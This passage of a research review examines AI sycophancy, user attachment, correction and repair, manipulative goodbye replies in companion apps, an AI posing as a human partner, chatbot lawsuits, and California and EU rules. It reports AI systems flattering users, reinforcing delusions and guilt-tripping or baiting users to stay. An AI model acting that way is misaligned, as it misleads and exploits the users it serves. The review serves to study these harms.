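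People can also like and trust an AI's advice without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding decision about how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Participants decided after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, after talking to another participant, or without advice. The study involved 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

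| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The data were about two to six times as likely if advice made no difference as if it did, depending on which two groups are compared. Yet participants rated the AI advisers as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. The AI advisers were also more sycophantic, with 87% affirming what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

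This may not mean that people resist validation well when they have money at stake, because someone who wants to give £20, hears that £20 is a fine choice and gives £20 may have accepted the validation completely. Their donation can't show whether the AI made them surer of their choice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measured confidence directly and found that a deliberately sycophantic AI strengthened people's confidence in the choice they were leaning towards, while an ordinary AI slightly weakened it.

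The amounts the AI suggested are a better test of whether people simply did as they were told. The AI named an amount in 63.9% of conversations, and its average suggestion was £36.70. That is well above the average gift in that group, although the group's average includes people who received no suggestion. The conversations lasted about four minutes and participants had no history with the AI, so the result is not direct evidence about people who have one.

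### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied both whether users had an established bond with the AI and how much it validated them. Cheng and colleagues varied validation and tone, but their participants had no history with the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues varied validation in a three-week trial, and Kirk and colleagues varied warmth in a month-long one, but neither trial varied validation and warmth separately.

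An experiment that could settle the question would have two stages. In the first, researchers would randomly assign people to use either a warm, relationship-seeking AI or a neutral one for two or three months. The two AIs would need to be equally helpful, know the same amount about the user and agree with the user equally often, or the groups would differ in more than attachment. Researchers could check how agreeable the AIs seemed by having participants rate them on *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire on which people gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher sycophancy scores than less sycophantic ones. They would then measure each participant's attachment.

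In the second stage, everyone would discuss a belief that the researchers know to be false or unsupported. Participants would be randomly assigned to have the AI validate the belief or reply neutrally, with the same wording used for both groups. Afterwards, where the AI couldn't see their answers, they would rate how sure they were of the belief and make a decision that carried a penalty if they were wrong. This privacy would help to separate real belief from a wish to please the AI.

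The size of the sample is a serious obstacle. In the invented example that introduced the moderation formula, b3 was 10 percentage points. The number of people needed in each of the four groups is roughly

n = 7.84 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / b3²

Here p is the share of each group that ends up believing the claim, and b3 is written as a proportion (0.10). The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares are 10%, 30%, 15% and 45%, the study needs about 530 people per group, or 2,100 in all, which is feasible.

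But researchers can only assign people to a warm AI; they can't make them attached to it. Suppose 30% of people become attached to the warm AI and 10% to the neutral one. Attachment then differs by only 20 percentage points between the groups, so the difference the study has to detect shrinks from 10 points to 2. Because the formula divides by the square of this difference (b3), the study would need 25 times as many people, or about 50,000. A trial the size of the British one could easily miss an effect of attachment that was substantial among the people who became attached.

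Researchers could reduce this number considerably by asking each participant about a dozen beliefs, having the AI validate half of them, and measuring confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of as a yes or no. They could also recruit people who are already attached to an AI and randomise only the reply. That would need far fewer participants, but attached and unattached users would again differ in loneliness and much else.

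Either design would be more useful if some of the replies came from an unfamiliar AI, with the same wording. If attached users accept more validation only from the AI they know, the bond is probably the reason. If they accept more from both, they are probably easier to persuade in general, and ending the relationship with one AI would do little to protect them.

Ethics limits which false beliefs such a study can test. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run experiments on whether chatbots worsen delusions, and few review boards would allow researchers to convince someone that their sister is a thief. Researchers could use minor false beliefs, such as which of two appliances costs less to run, and correct them at the end. But people have little reason to cling to such beliefs, so a study could find that attachment has no effect on them even if it does affect beliefs about family.

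## Whether attached users accept correction from the AI

Attachment could make an AI's corrections more credible, or it could make them feel like a betrayal. If the AI tells the user who suspects their sister, "I don't think that shows she's after the money," the user might take this seriously because it comes from an AI they're attached to, or be hurt because they had counted on it to take their side.

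The moderation formula can express both predictions if correction (C) takes the place of validation:

Y = b0 + b1·C + b2·A + b3·C·A

Y and A mean the same as before, and C is 1 if the AI disputes the plot and 0 if it replies neutrally. Suppose that correction lowers the share of unattached users who believe in the plot from 40% to 30%, so that b1 is −10. If the bond gives the AI credibility, b3 is also negative. If b3 is −10, correction would lower the share of attached users who believe in the plot by 20 points. If correction feels like betrayal, b3 is positive, and if it is +10, correction would not change the share of attached users who believe. A user can feel hurt and still change their mind, so researchers need to measure beliefs separately from feelings about the AI.

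### Criticism from people we trust

Some of the closest human evidence comes from the training of doctors. *Building bridges in the emergency room* explains that Telio and colleagues borrowed the therapeutic alliance to describe trainees and their supervisors because supervisors, like therapists, give feedback meant to change what someone knows, how they see themselves and what they do. This "educational alliance" has the same parts as the therapeutic one. *How progress evaluations are used in postgraduate education with longitudinal supervisor-trainee relationships* reports that Telio and colleagues found that how credible trainees judged the relationship to be was strongly related to how they interpreted the feedback. *The Educational Alliance* stresses trust that the supervisor means well and has something useful to say.

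Liking a supervisor isn't enough to make a trainee accept correction, though. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review, reports that trainees are more likely to accept feedback from a clinician they respect and whose values they share, and to discount it from someone who seems to lack knowledge. Supervisors are also more credible when they have watched the trainee at work, whereas an AI has never watched the sister do anything.

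Some trainees don't look for a relationship with the person giving feedback. In *Are we generating more assessments without added value?*, one surgical trainee wanted feedback from someone who had done the procedure thousands of times, and didn't mind whether they knew each other. Others found criticism easier to take in from a person who was invested in them. Much of this research relies on interviews and focus groups with trainees, so it can't establish that a better relationship makes them accept more criticism.

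School experiments published in 2014 by the psychologists David Yeager, Geoffrey Cohen and their colleagues tested whether a short message can partly substitute for a relationship. Teachers wrote critical comments on pupils' essays, and each pupil received one of two notes at random. One note said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them. The other said only that the comments were feedback. Black pupils, who had more reason to suspect that criticism reflected bias, were much more likely to revise their essays after the first note.

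The note changed what the pupil could infer from the criticism without changing the criticism itself. An AI could try something similar by telling the user that it is being strict about the evidence because the user would want to be fair to their sister. But pupils take a teacher's high expectations seriously partly because teachers don't praise every essay, so an AI that has praised everything for six months may sound less sincere.

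### How people react when an AI disagrees

People generally think less of an AI that disagrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to AI assistants with various personalities and opinions. They found the assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but sharing a personality made little or no difference. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less and felt less close to it when it always opposed them. This may be partly due to the design, because a chatbot that opposes whatever the user thinks can seem to contradict itself.

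Users often resent an AI that questions a choice they have already made. Participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) described a challenging chatbot as "snarky" and "rude", and one felt it wasn't doing what they had asked. Others felt guilty, which made them uncomfortable instead of reflective. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that invalidating replies made people like and trust a companion chatbot less.

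Participants in the experiments by Naveed and Fain gave lower ratings to the version of the AI that put accuracy first, but they talked to it for about as long as others did to the more agreeable versions. In the policy discussions, people moved towards a more extreme opinion 19% of the time with this version and 28% of the time with the ordinary one, although this comparison is only descriptive. In the email task, people who used the accurate version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those who used a softly sycophantic one, so they seem to have acted on its criticism despite not liking it much.

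Trust after a disagreement depends on who turns out to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) followed people through four rounds with an assistant, with feedback along the way. When people disagreed with a helpful assistant, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first round and 95% in the fourth. An unhelpful assistant persuaded them 56% of the time in the first round and 35% in the fourth. But in a final round after these four, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 61% of the time, significantly more than chance. Someone who argues with an AI about a sister's motives gets no such feedback unless they go and find out, so an AI that was right to disagree may never gain trust for it.

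Repeated disagreement from an AI doesn't necessarily make people less willing to accept its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), one group received AI advice on every question. Among the 55 experts in that group, those who had met with more disagreement were no less likely to accept the AI's advice later, while non-experts who had met with more disagreement accepted more. This is a correlation, and an AI may disagree most with the people who know least and so have the most reason to follow its advice.

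All of these experiments used AIs that the researchers had set up, so participants had no long history with them. They show how much disagreement hurts an AI's standing with users who have hardly any relationship with it.

### AI dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The best evidence that an AI can correct firmly held beliefs starts with a 2024 study in *Science*. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then answered those specific reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025, Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the AI's reputation for neutrality can't be the whole explanation.

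In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tested what made the AI persuasive. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory talked to one of several versions of the AI. The table shows how far their belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
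| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the ordinary one. In the second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the ordinary dialogue, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. A back-and-forth conversation may help a little, but a single message produced most of the effect.

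Rapport made no visible difference to how much the AI reduced belief. The AI that was told only to inform did far less to build rapport than the ordinary version (by 1.42 standard deviations), yet it reduced belief about as much. The AI without evidence built as much rapport as the ordinary version but had about a third of its effect on belief. The experiments could detect only large differences between versions, so they could have missed a modest contribution from warmth.

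Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with an additional 2.1-point drop in belief after correction. If that association is causal, a bond that raised someone's trust by two points would make correction lower their belief by about four more points. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust, so the AI didn't need much trust to be effective.

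The researchers in these experiments did not measure whether participants had an established bond with the AI. Most participants also kept leaning towards their theory. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the ordinary dialogue in the first experiment, and 23.1% did in the second.

A more serious obstacle to applying the result to the sister is that the AI has no bank statements to check. It can explain why the flag on the moon seemed to wave because those facts are public. With the sister, it can only suggest another explanation for her silence and point out what the user doesn't know. Costello and colleagues counted alternative explanations together with conflicting evidence, so their results don't show how well such explanations would work alone. Without evidence, an AI may therefore have to rely more on the user's trust than it does when debunking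 a public conspiracy theory.

### Three replies to an objection

Suppose the AI in the invented case tells the user that slow answers don't show what the sister is doing with the money, and the user replies, "I thought you were on my side."

The AI could give in: "I am, and I'm sorry. You know her far better than I do. It does sound like she's hiding something." It could restate its view coldly: "The information provided does not show that your sister is taking money. My answer is unchanged." Or it could acknowledge the strain and keep its judgement: "I can see why that stung, after the months you've had. I started defending her before I'd asked what worries you most. I still can't tell from slow replies what she's doing with the money. Could you ask her for a list of what she's paid since March?"

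If the AI gives in when a user objects to a correction, it drops the disputed point and endorses the user's accusation. A therapist would come back to that point. The AI's reply is easy to mistake for repairing the relationship because it contains an apology and ends the tension.

If an AI first defends the user's sister and then changes its mind, the user may end up surer of their own view than if the AI had agreed at once. The AI appears to have weighed both sides, so the user could reasonably take its agreement as stronger evidence, although they had only expressed hurt.

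The cold reply keeps the correction but gives the user no reason to think about it further. They may type "fine" and drop the subject, or ask another AI. In the third reply, the AI apologises only for how it raised the point, and it gives the user something to find out.

An AI can keep its judgement and still revise it when the user offers relevant evidence. If the user answers that the sister has twice refused to show anyone the accounts, the AI should become more suspicious of her. If the user answers only that they feel abandoned, the AI has evidence of how they feel but none about the sister. Its reply repairs the relationship with the user without giving in to them if its opinion of the sister changes only in the first case.

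Giving in could cancel out any advantage of a bond. If users never accept a correction that the AI has withdrawn, the share of users corrected is

corrected = (1 − objection rate × rate of giving in) × acceptance rate

Here the acceptance rate is the share of users who accept a correction that the AI maintains. In this invented example, the AI withdraws its correction after half of all objections.

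| Users | Object | Accept a correction that stands | Corrected | Corrected if the AI never gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattached | 20% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Attached | 60% | 36% | 25% | 36% |

Attached users find the AI more credible, but if they also object more often, fewer of them may end up corrected. Whether they do object more is unknown, but the possibility is a practical worry because Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic about twice as often in conversations where users objected.

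### Tests of repair by AI

In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking on 21 short scripted conversations in which a user's relationship with a mental health chatbot came under strain. The models put every rupture in the right broad category, while 22 mental health experts agreed with the official label only 73% of the time. This doesn't mean the models understood the conversations better, because the scripts came from a manual's definitions and the models matched explicit phrases to categories, whereas the experts considered tone, context and what the user had left unsaid.

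The experts rated the models' repair attempts as only moderately effective, with problems in timing, depth and fit. Each model also used some methods more than others. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of the 21 cases, and ChatGPT validated the user's defensiveness in 10. Both are legitimate repair methods, but if a correction caused the strain, either could easily lead the model to drop the correction. The models wrote only one reply to each script, so the test couldn't show whether they would have returned to the correction later.

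In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a counsellor repairing a client's trust. One AI plays the client, whose trust rises and falls, and another plays the counsellor, who can see only the conversation. The counsellor checks in once after a small strain, but after a large one it pauses the work and follows a therapist's repair steps over several turns. It then keeps the same task and changes its approach, unless the client refuses the activity itself.

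In one session, Marcus, a simulated client who is anxious about going to the cinema alone, withdraws when the counsellor keeps pressing him for exact thoughts. After the repair, they still examine his fear, but in a way he finds more comfortable. Twenty licensed therapists judged the repairs and revised plans largely appropriate. But Chai and colleagues wrote the rules that determine when a simulated client's trust recovers, and a real person may not follow them. The simulation also didn't test whether anyone gave up a false belief.

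Research on AI apologies mostly concerns the AI's own mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people broadly preferred apologies that explained the error over routine or empathic ones. An AI that has correctly disputed a user's belief has no error to explain, and an apology that implied one would mislead. No published study seems to have had an AI correct attached users and repair the resulting strain, then measured what the users believed.

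### When a familiar AI changed

The evidence on people who really were attached comes from changes they didn't ask for. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Boles writes that the new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Attached users therefore switched overnight to an AI that agreed with them less readily.

Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment, and 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical purposes. One user complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and was "even daring to make demands". A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

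This seems to support the betrayal prediction, though people were angry about more than the new model's manner. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to protest in terms of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 comparison of GPT generations, disputes in its title the common complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. Users may have mistaken some other change for coldness, perhaps in part a greater readiness to disagree.

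From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. A user attached to GPT-4o might therefore be moved to an unfamiliar model when they were most upset. Any correction from the new model would lack whatever credibility GPT-4o had gained through the user's attachment.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Another 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts that could be interpreted were mainly about alternatives.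 People who post under a hashtag about keeping a model are unlikely to be typical users, but the posts suggest that some of them did not see another capable AI as a substitute.

In the Harvard study of grief that Boles reports, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues compared two such changes: a February 2023 update that stopped Replika companions from taking part in erotic roleplay, and the arrival of GPT-5. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

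| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", and some Replika users took the change as a romantic rejection. The posts mention mental health, but these mentions are not diagnoses. Keen Reddit users may also react more strongly than most people.

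These reactions show that attached users can experience a sudden change in an AI's manner as losing a companion. They are weaker evidence about how users respond to correction, because neither update consisted of a familiar AI disputing one belief in its usual voice. But if the AI had never disagreed before, its first disagreement might seem like another such change. This would be less likely if the AI had disagreed occasionally from the start.

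Trust is also harder to repair after an update. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that a person who breaks someone's trust can admit it and behave better, whereas the company that changes an AI takes no part in the conversation. Users often try to restore the relationship themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and Reddit discussions, describes people who write instructions for their companion's behaviour to preserve the relationship when updates disrupt it. A user who finds the AI's disagreement out of character could write similar instructions to stop it.

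### Users who ask for disagreement

Other users write instructions to make the AI disagree more. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Roughly 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct errors, and reported that it now did. Others asked it what they were overlooking, or worded their questions to hide the answer they hoped for.

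Some users had noticed that the AI tended to agree with them. Some proposed ideas they knew were bad and saw the AI approve them. Some put the same question to another model, or asked the question twice with a different slant and got opposite answers. One complained that ChatGPT said they were right whenever they objected, even when they were wrong.

Discovering the AI's flattery didn't always help users. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed, then realised how readily the AI praised everything and lost all motivation to continue. They went from believing the AI completely to not knowing what to believe, which makes it harder to accept a sound correction.

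Not everyone wanted less affirmation. About 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, close to the 9% that expressed serious concern. All these percentages are rough because they come from keyword counts. People dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation often valued affirmation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. When users argued about a woman going through a divorce whose AI had only ever flattered her, one replied that flattery seemed to be exactly what she needed.

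The study didn't measure attachment, so it can't show whether the people who asked for disagreement were attached to the AI. At least one seems to have felt something like attachment. That person described accepting the AI's flattery out of loneliness, then later giving up personal conversations with it.

Some users tested ChatGPT by pretending to be somebody else. The user in the invented case could do this by switching off the AI's memory, opening a new conversation and telling the story as the sister might. In her version, their father needs care, the bills are piling up and her sibling keeps sending suspicious messages. If the AI takes the sister's side just as warmly, its earlier agreement with the user was weak evidence about the sister.

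## How attachment can be used to manipulate

Manipulation through attachment happens when someone wants something from the user, such as money or another hour in the app, and uses the user's bond with the AI to get it. Much of the harmful validation in ordinary use has no such purpose. For example, a model might agree that a user's sister is plotting against them because its training rewarded agreement, even though no one at the company wants the family to fall out.

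### Whose aim the influence serves

A single reply may not show whether an AI is flattering the user or steering them, but the difference becomes clearer when the user changes their mind. If the user decides that the sister is honest after all, a sycophantic AI will probably agree with that too. An AI that earns referral fees from a law firm would keep encouraging the suspicion, because the firm earns nothing if they reconcile.

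Researchers could distinguish manipulation from sycophancy by having people who lean in opposite directions consult the same AI. Sycophancy would push each person further the way they already leaned, while manipulation would push them all towards one conclusion. Honest advice can also lead everyone to the same conclusion, so it matters whether that conclusion suits the user or whoever runs the AI. Sincerity matters too, because a therapist who suggests that a patient has repressed memories of abuse usually believes it, and may do great damage without manipulating anyone.

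Companies that earn more when people stay longer are a harder case. If a company keeps whichever version of a model best holds users' attention, the model may learn to write clingy messages that serve the company's aim, even though no employee wrote any.

Attachment helps a manipulator in several ways. After six months, a user may have told the AI about their divorce, their father's failing memory and roughly how much money is at stake, and people confide slightly more readily in a warmer AI. The user may also come back every night, which a fraudster who phones strangers can't count on. Someone fond of an AI may find it awkward to refuse what it asks. Whoever controls the AI can also threaten to take it away, or charge the user to keep it.

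### When users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how apps respond when a user tries to leave. They tested five companion apps and a wellness app called Flourish, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now".

Across the five companion apps, the researchers classed 37.4% of replies to a goodbye as emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. Another app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the AI.

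The 37.4% figure depends on a fairly broad definition, which includes things a friend might say, such as "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been written to be possessive. The audit also can't show that any company planned the behaviour, although the result for Flourish suggests that a companion can easily work without it.

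To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies at random, and the person could then leave or keep talking. Another 1,137 people only read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly different for this group.

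| The AI's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

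The study's headline result is that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, which seems to be based on the number of messages sent after the hint. The hint kept people about 82 seconds longer, which is hardly a harm in itself but could add up over many evenings.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was associated with more messages after every manipulative reply, but not with more time, perhaps because people stayed only long enough to tell the AI off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Participants rated these feelings after the conversation had ended, so the ratings may partly reflect the extra time they spent talking rather than what made them stay.

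The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user answered politely. Many people apparently felt that they shouldn't just leave, even after only 15 minutes with a program.

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the AI's novelty and some participants' loneliness can't explain the average differences between the replies. A bond doesn't seem necessary for the hint to work. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was equally effective after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

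However, ten extra minutes are too few to form a bond, and this experiment tested only the reply that works through curiosity. An appeal to guilt ought to depend far more on attachment. "I exist solely for you" was the weakest appeal in the table, but participants had just met the AI that said it, and it might be much harder to ignore after six months with the same AI.

The hint also caused no backlash, since people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral farewell. A company that dropped only the tactics users complain about would therefore keep the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

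### When the AI poses as a person

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks, then steer them towards a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human operators in a harmless imitation of such a relationship. For seven days, 22 participants, mostly from a university, each texted two partners they believed were people, though one was the language model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install an app.

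Participants trusted the AI partner more overall than the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for feeling connected (p = 0.020), but was not significant for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076). About 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner.

In a group of 22, those percentages are about ten people and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but a gap of six people is weak evidence. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partner recommended a puzzle app, and students may have had more use for the productivity app.

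A stronger bond with the AI partner is a plausible explanation for the gap, and one participant said that the AI partner "made me feel heard and understood". Novelty and participants' own vulnerability don't explain the gap, because both partners were new and each participant dealt with both. But participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and this greater contact could explain the gap too. Higher trust went together with higher compliance, but this doesn't show that the trust produced the compliance.

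The experiment suggests that a language model can win people's trust within a week if they think it is human. It provides little evidence about attachment to something a person knows is an AI. Installing a free app also takes much less trust than sending a stranger your savings.

### Allegations in court

Several lawsuits allege that companies exploited users' bonds with an AI. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker.

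In the case that went furthest, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

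That distinction could matter for sycophancy, because a general habit of agreeing with users looks like a design feature, while one false statement about a sister looks more like an idea. No court decided the point in this case because the parties settled, and the case ended on 15 October 2026. Three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements that month. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

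On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. This is close to the claim that attachment makes harmful validation harder to resist, but it is an allegation. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system is perfect. The suits against OpenAI, which also include one that Florida filed in June and dozens from private plaintiffs, are still open.

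*Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) summarises seven of the private suits, filed in California in 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern delusions or psychosis. No court had ruled on them by March 2026.

One of the seven plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered mathematics that could break security systems. He asked more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and by his account it reassured him. He also alleges that it urged him to buy a subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners", and he bought one. If that is accurate, the praise that sustained his false belief also led him to subscribe. It wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended this, or that Brooks was attached to the AI. Someone excited about a discovery could have responded the same way without feeling any affection for the AI.

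### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript is good evidence of what the AI wrote and when. It can show who first raised a delusion, whether the user voiced doubts, and whether the AI answered them with reassurance or mentioned a crisis line. It can also show whether the user reported doing what the AI suggested.

A transcript can't show what the user would have done without the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a year 10 in every 10,000 vulnerable users would come to serious harm with a neutral AI, and 20 in 10,000 with a sycophantic one. Sycophancy would then account for half the harm, but it would appear in all 20 transcripts, and the transcripts alone might not reveal which ten users would have come to harm anyway. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and on these figures alone, the probability that sycophancy caused a given user's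 harm would be 50%. Medical records and the testimony of friends could raise or lower that probability.

Legal complaints quote the passages that help the plaintiff. Bélisle-Pipon is right that the complaints give researchers a rare look at how an AI behaves during a crisis, but goes too far in treating them as confirmation of a warning in an earlier paper, which Bélisle-Pipon co-wrote and all seven complaints cite. Seven cases chosen because they ended badly can't show how often such conversations end badly, or whether attachment to the AI affected the outcome.

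### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive state law of its kind. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People can sue for damages. The law covers any system that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to reach some general-purpose chatbots.

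None of these duties limits how readily a chatbot agrees with its users, even though a California Assembly analysis of the bill named sycophancy as the chief concern about companion chatbots. The law also does not forbid chatbots from appealing to guilt or curiosity when users say goodbye, although another California Legislature analysis warned that tactics for drawing lonely people back can amount to emotional manipulation.

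A second California law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, goes much further for users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, but most of its duties begin only on 1 July 2027, so they are not yet in force. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

- using praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
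- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- asking for purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

The ban on flattery covers only part of sycophancy, because the law has no general rule against endorsing unfounded claims. For example, the ban doesn't cover an AI telling a 15-year-old "you're right, your sister is plotting", because the statement contains no praise. Adults benefit from the children's protections only if an operator chooses to apply them to everyone instead of checking ages.

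Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when these techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Neither ban mentions sycophancy or attachment.

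These bans could well cover an AI that emptied a lonely widower's bank account by exploiting his fear of losing the AI. They would be harder to apply to an assistant that agrees too much because people rated agreement highly, since it isn't clear that this is a purposeful technique. A guilt-laden goodbye that delays the user by 26 seconds would probably not count as significant harm.

No published study seems to have measured whether these rules have changed how companions behave or how their users fare. The indirect evidence on disclosure is discouraging, because neither an AI label nor a warning about sycophancy clearly weakened an AI's influence in experiments. Disclosure could help people deceived about whom they are talking to, as in the romance-scam experiment, but criminals are unlikely to comply. Researchers could cheaply test the effect of Adam's Law by repeating the audit of goodbyes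 with accounts registered to teenagers, before and after July 2027.

### Comfort for isolated people

Limits on bonding with AI companions could take support away from people who have little other company. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) acknowledges that companions can offer support and comfort. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, he said that protections for children should not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to a California Legislature analysis.

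Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from earlier experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, the group that studied goodbyes. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In one comparison, it helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. When people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week, the conversations repeatedly reduced their loneliness. In the survey of students who used Replika, about 3% credited it with halting suicidal thoughts. There was no comparison group for that figure, but it would be reckless to ignore it.

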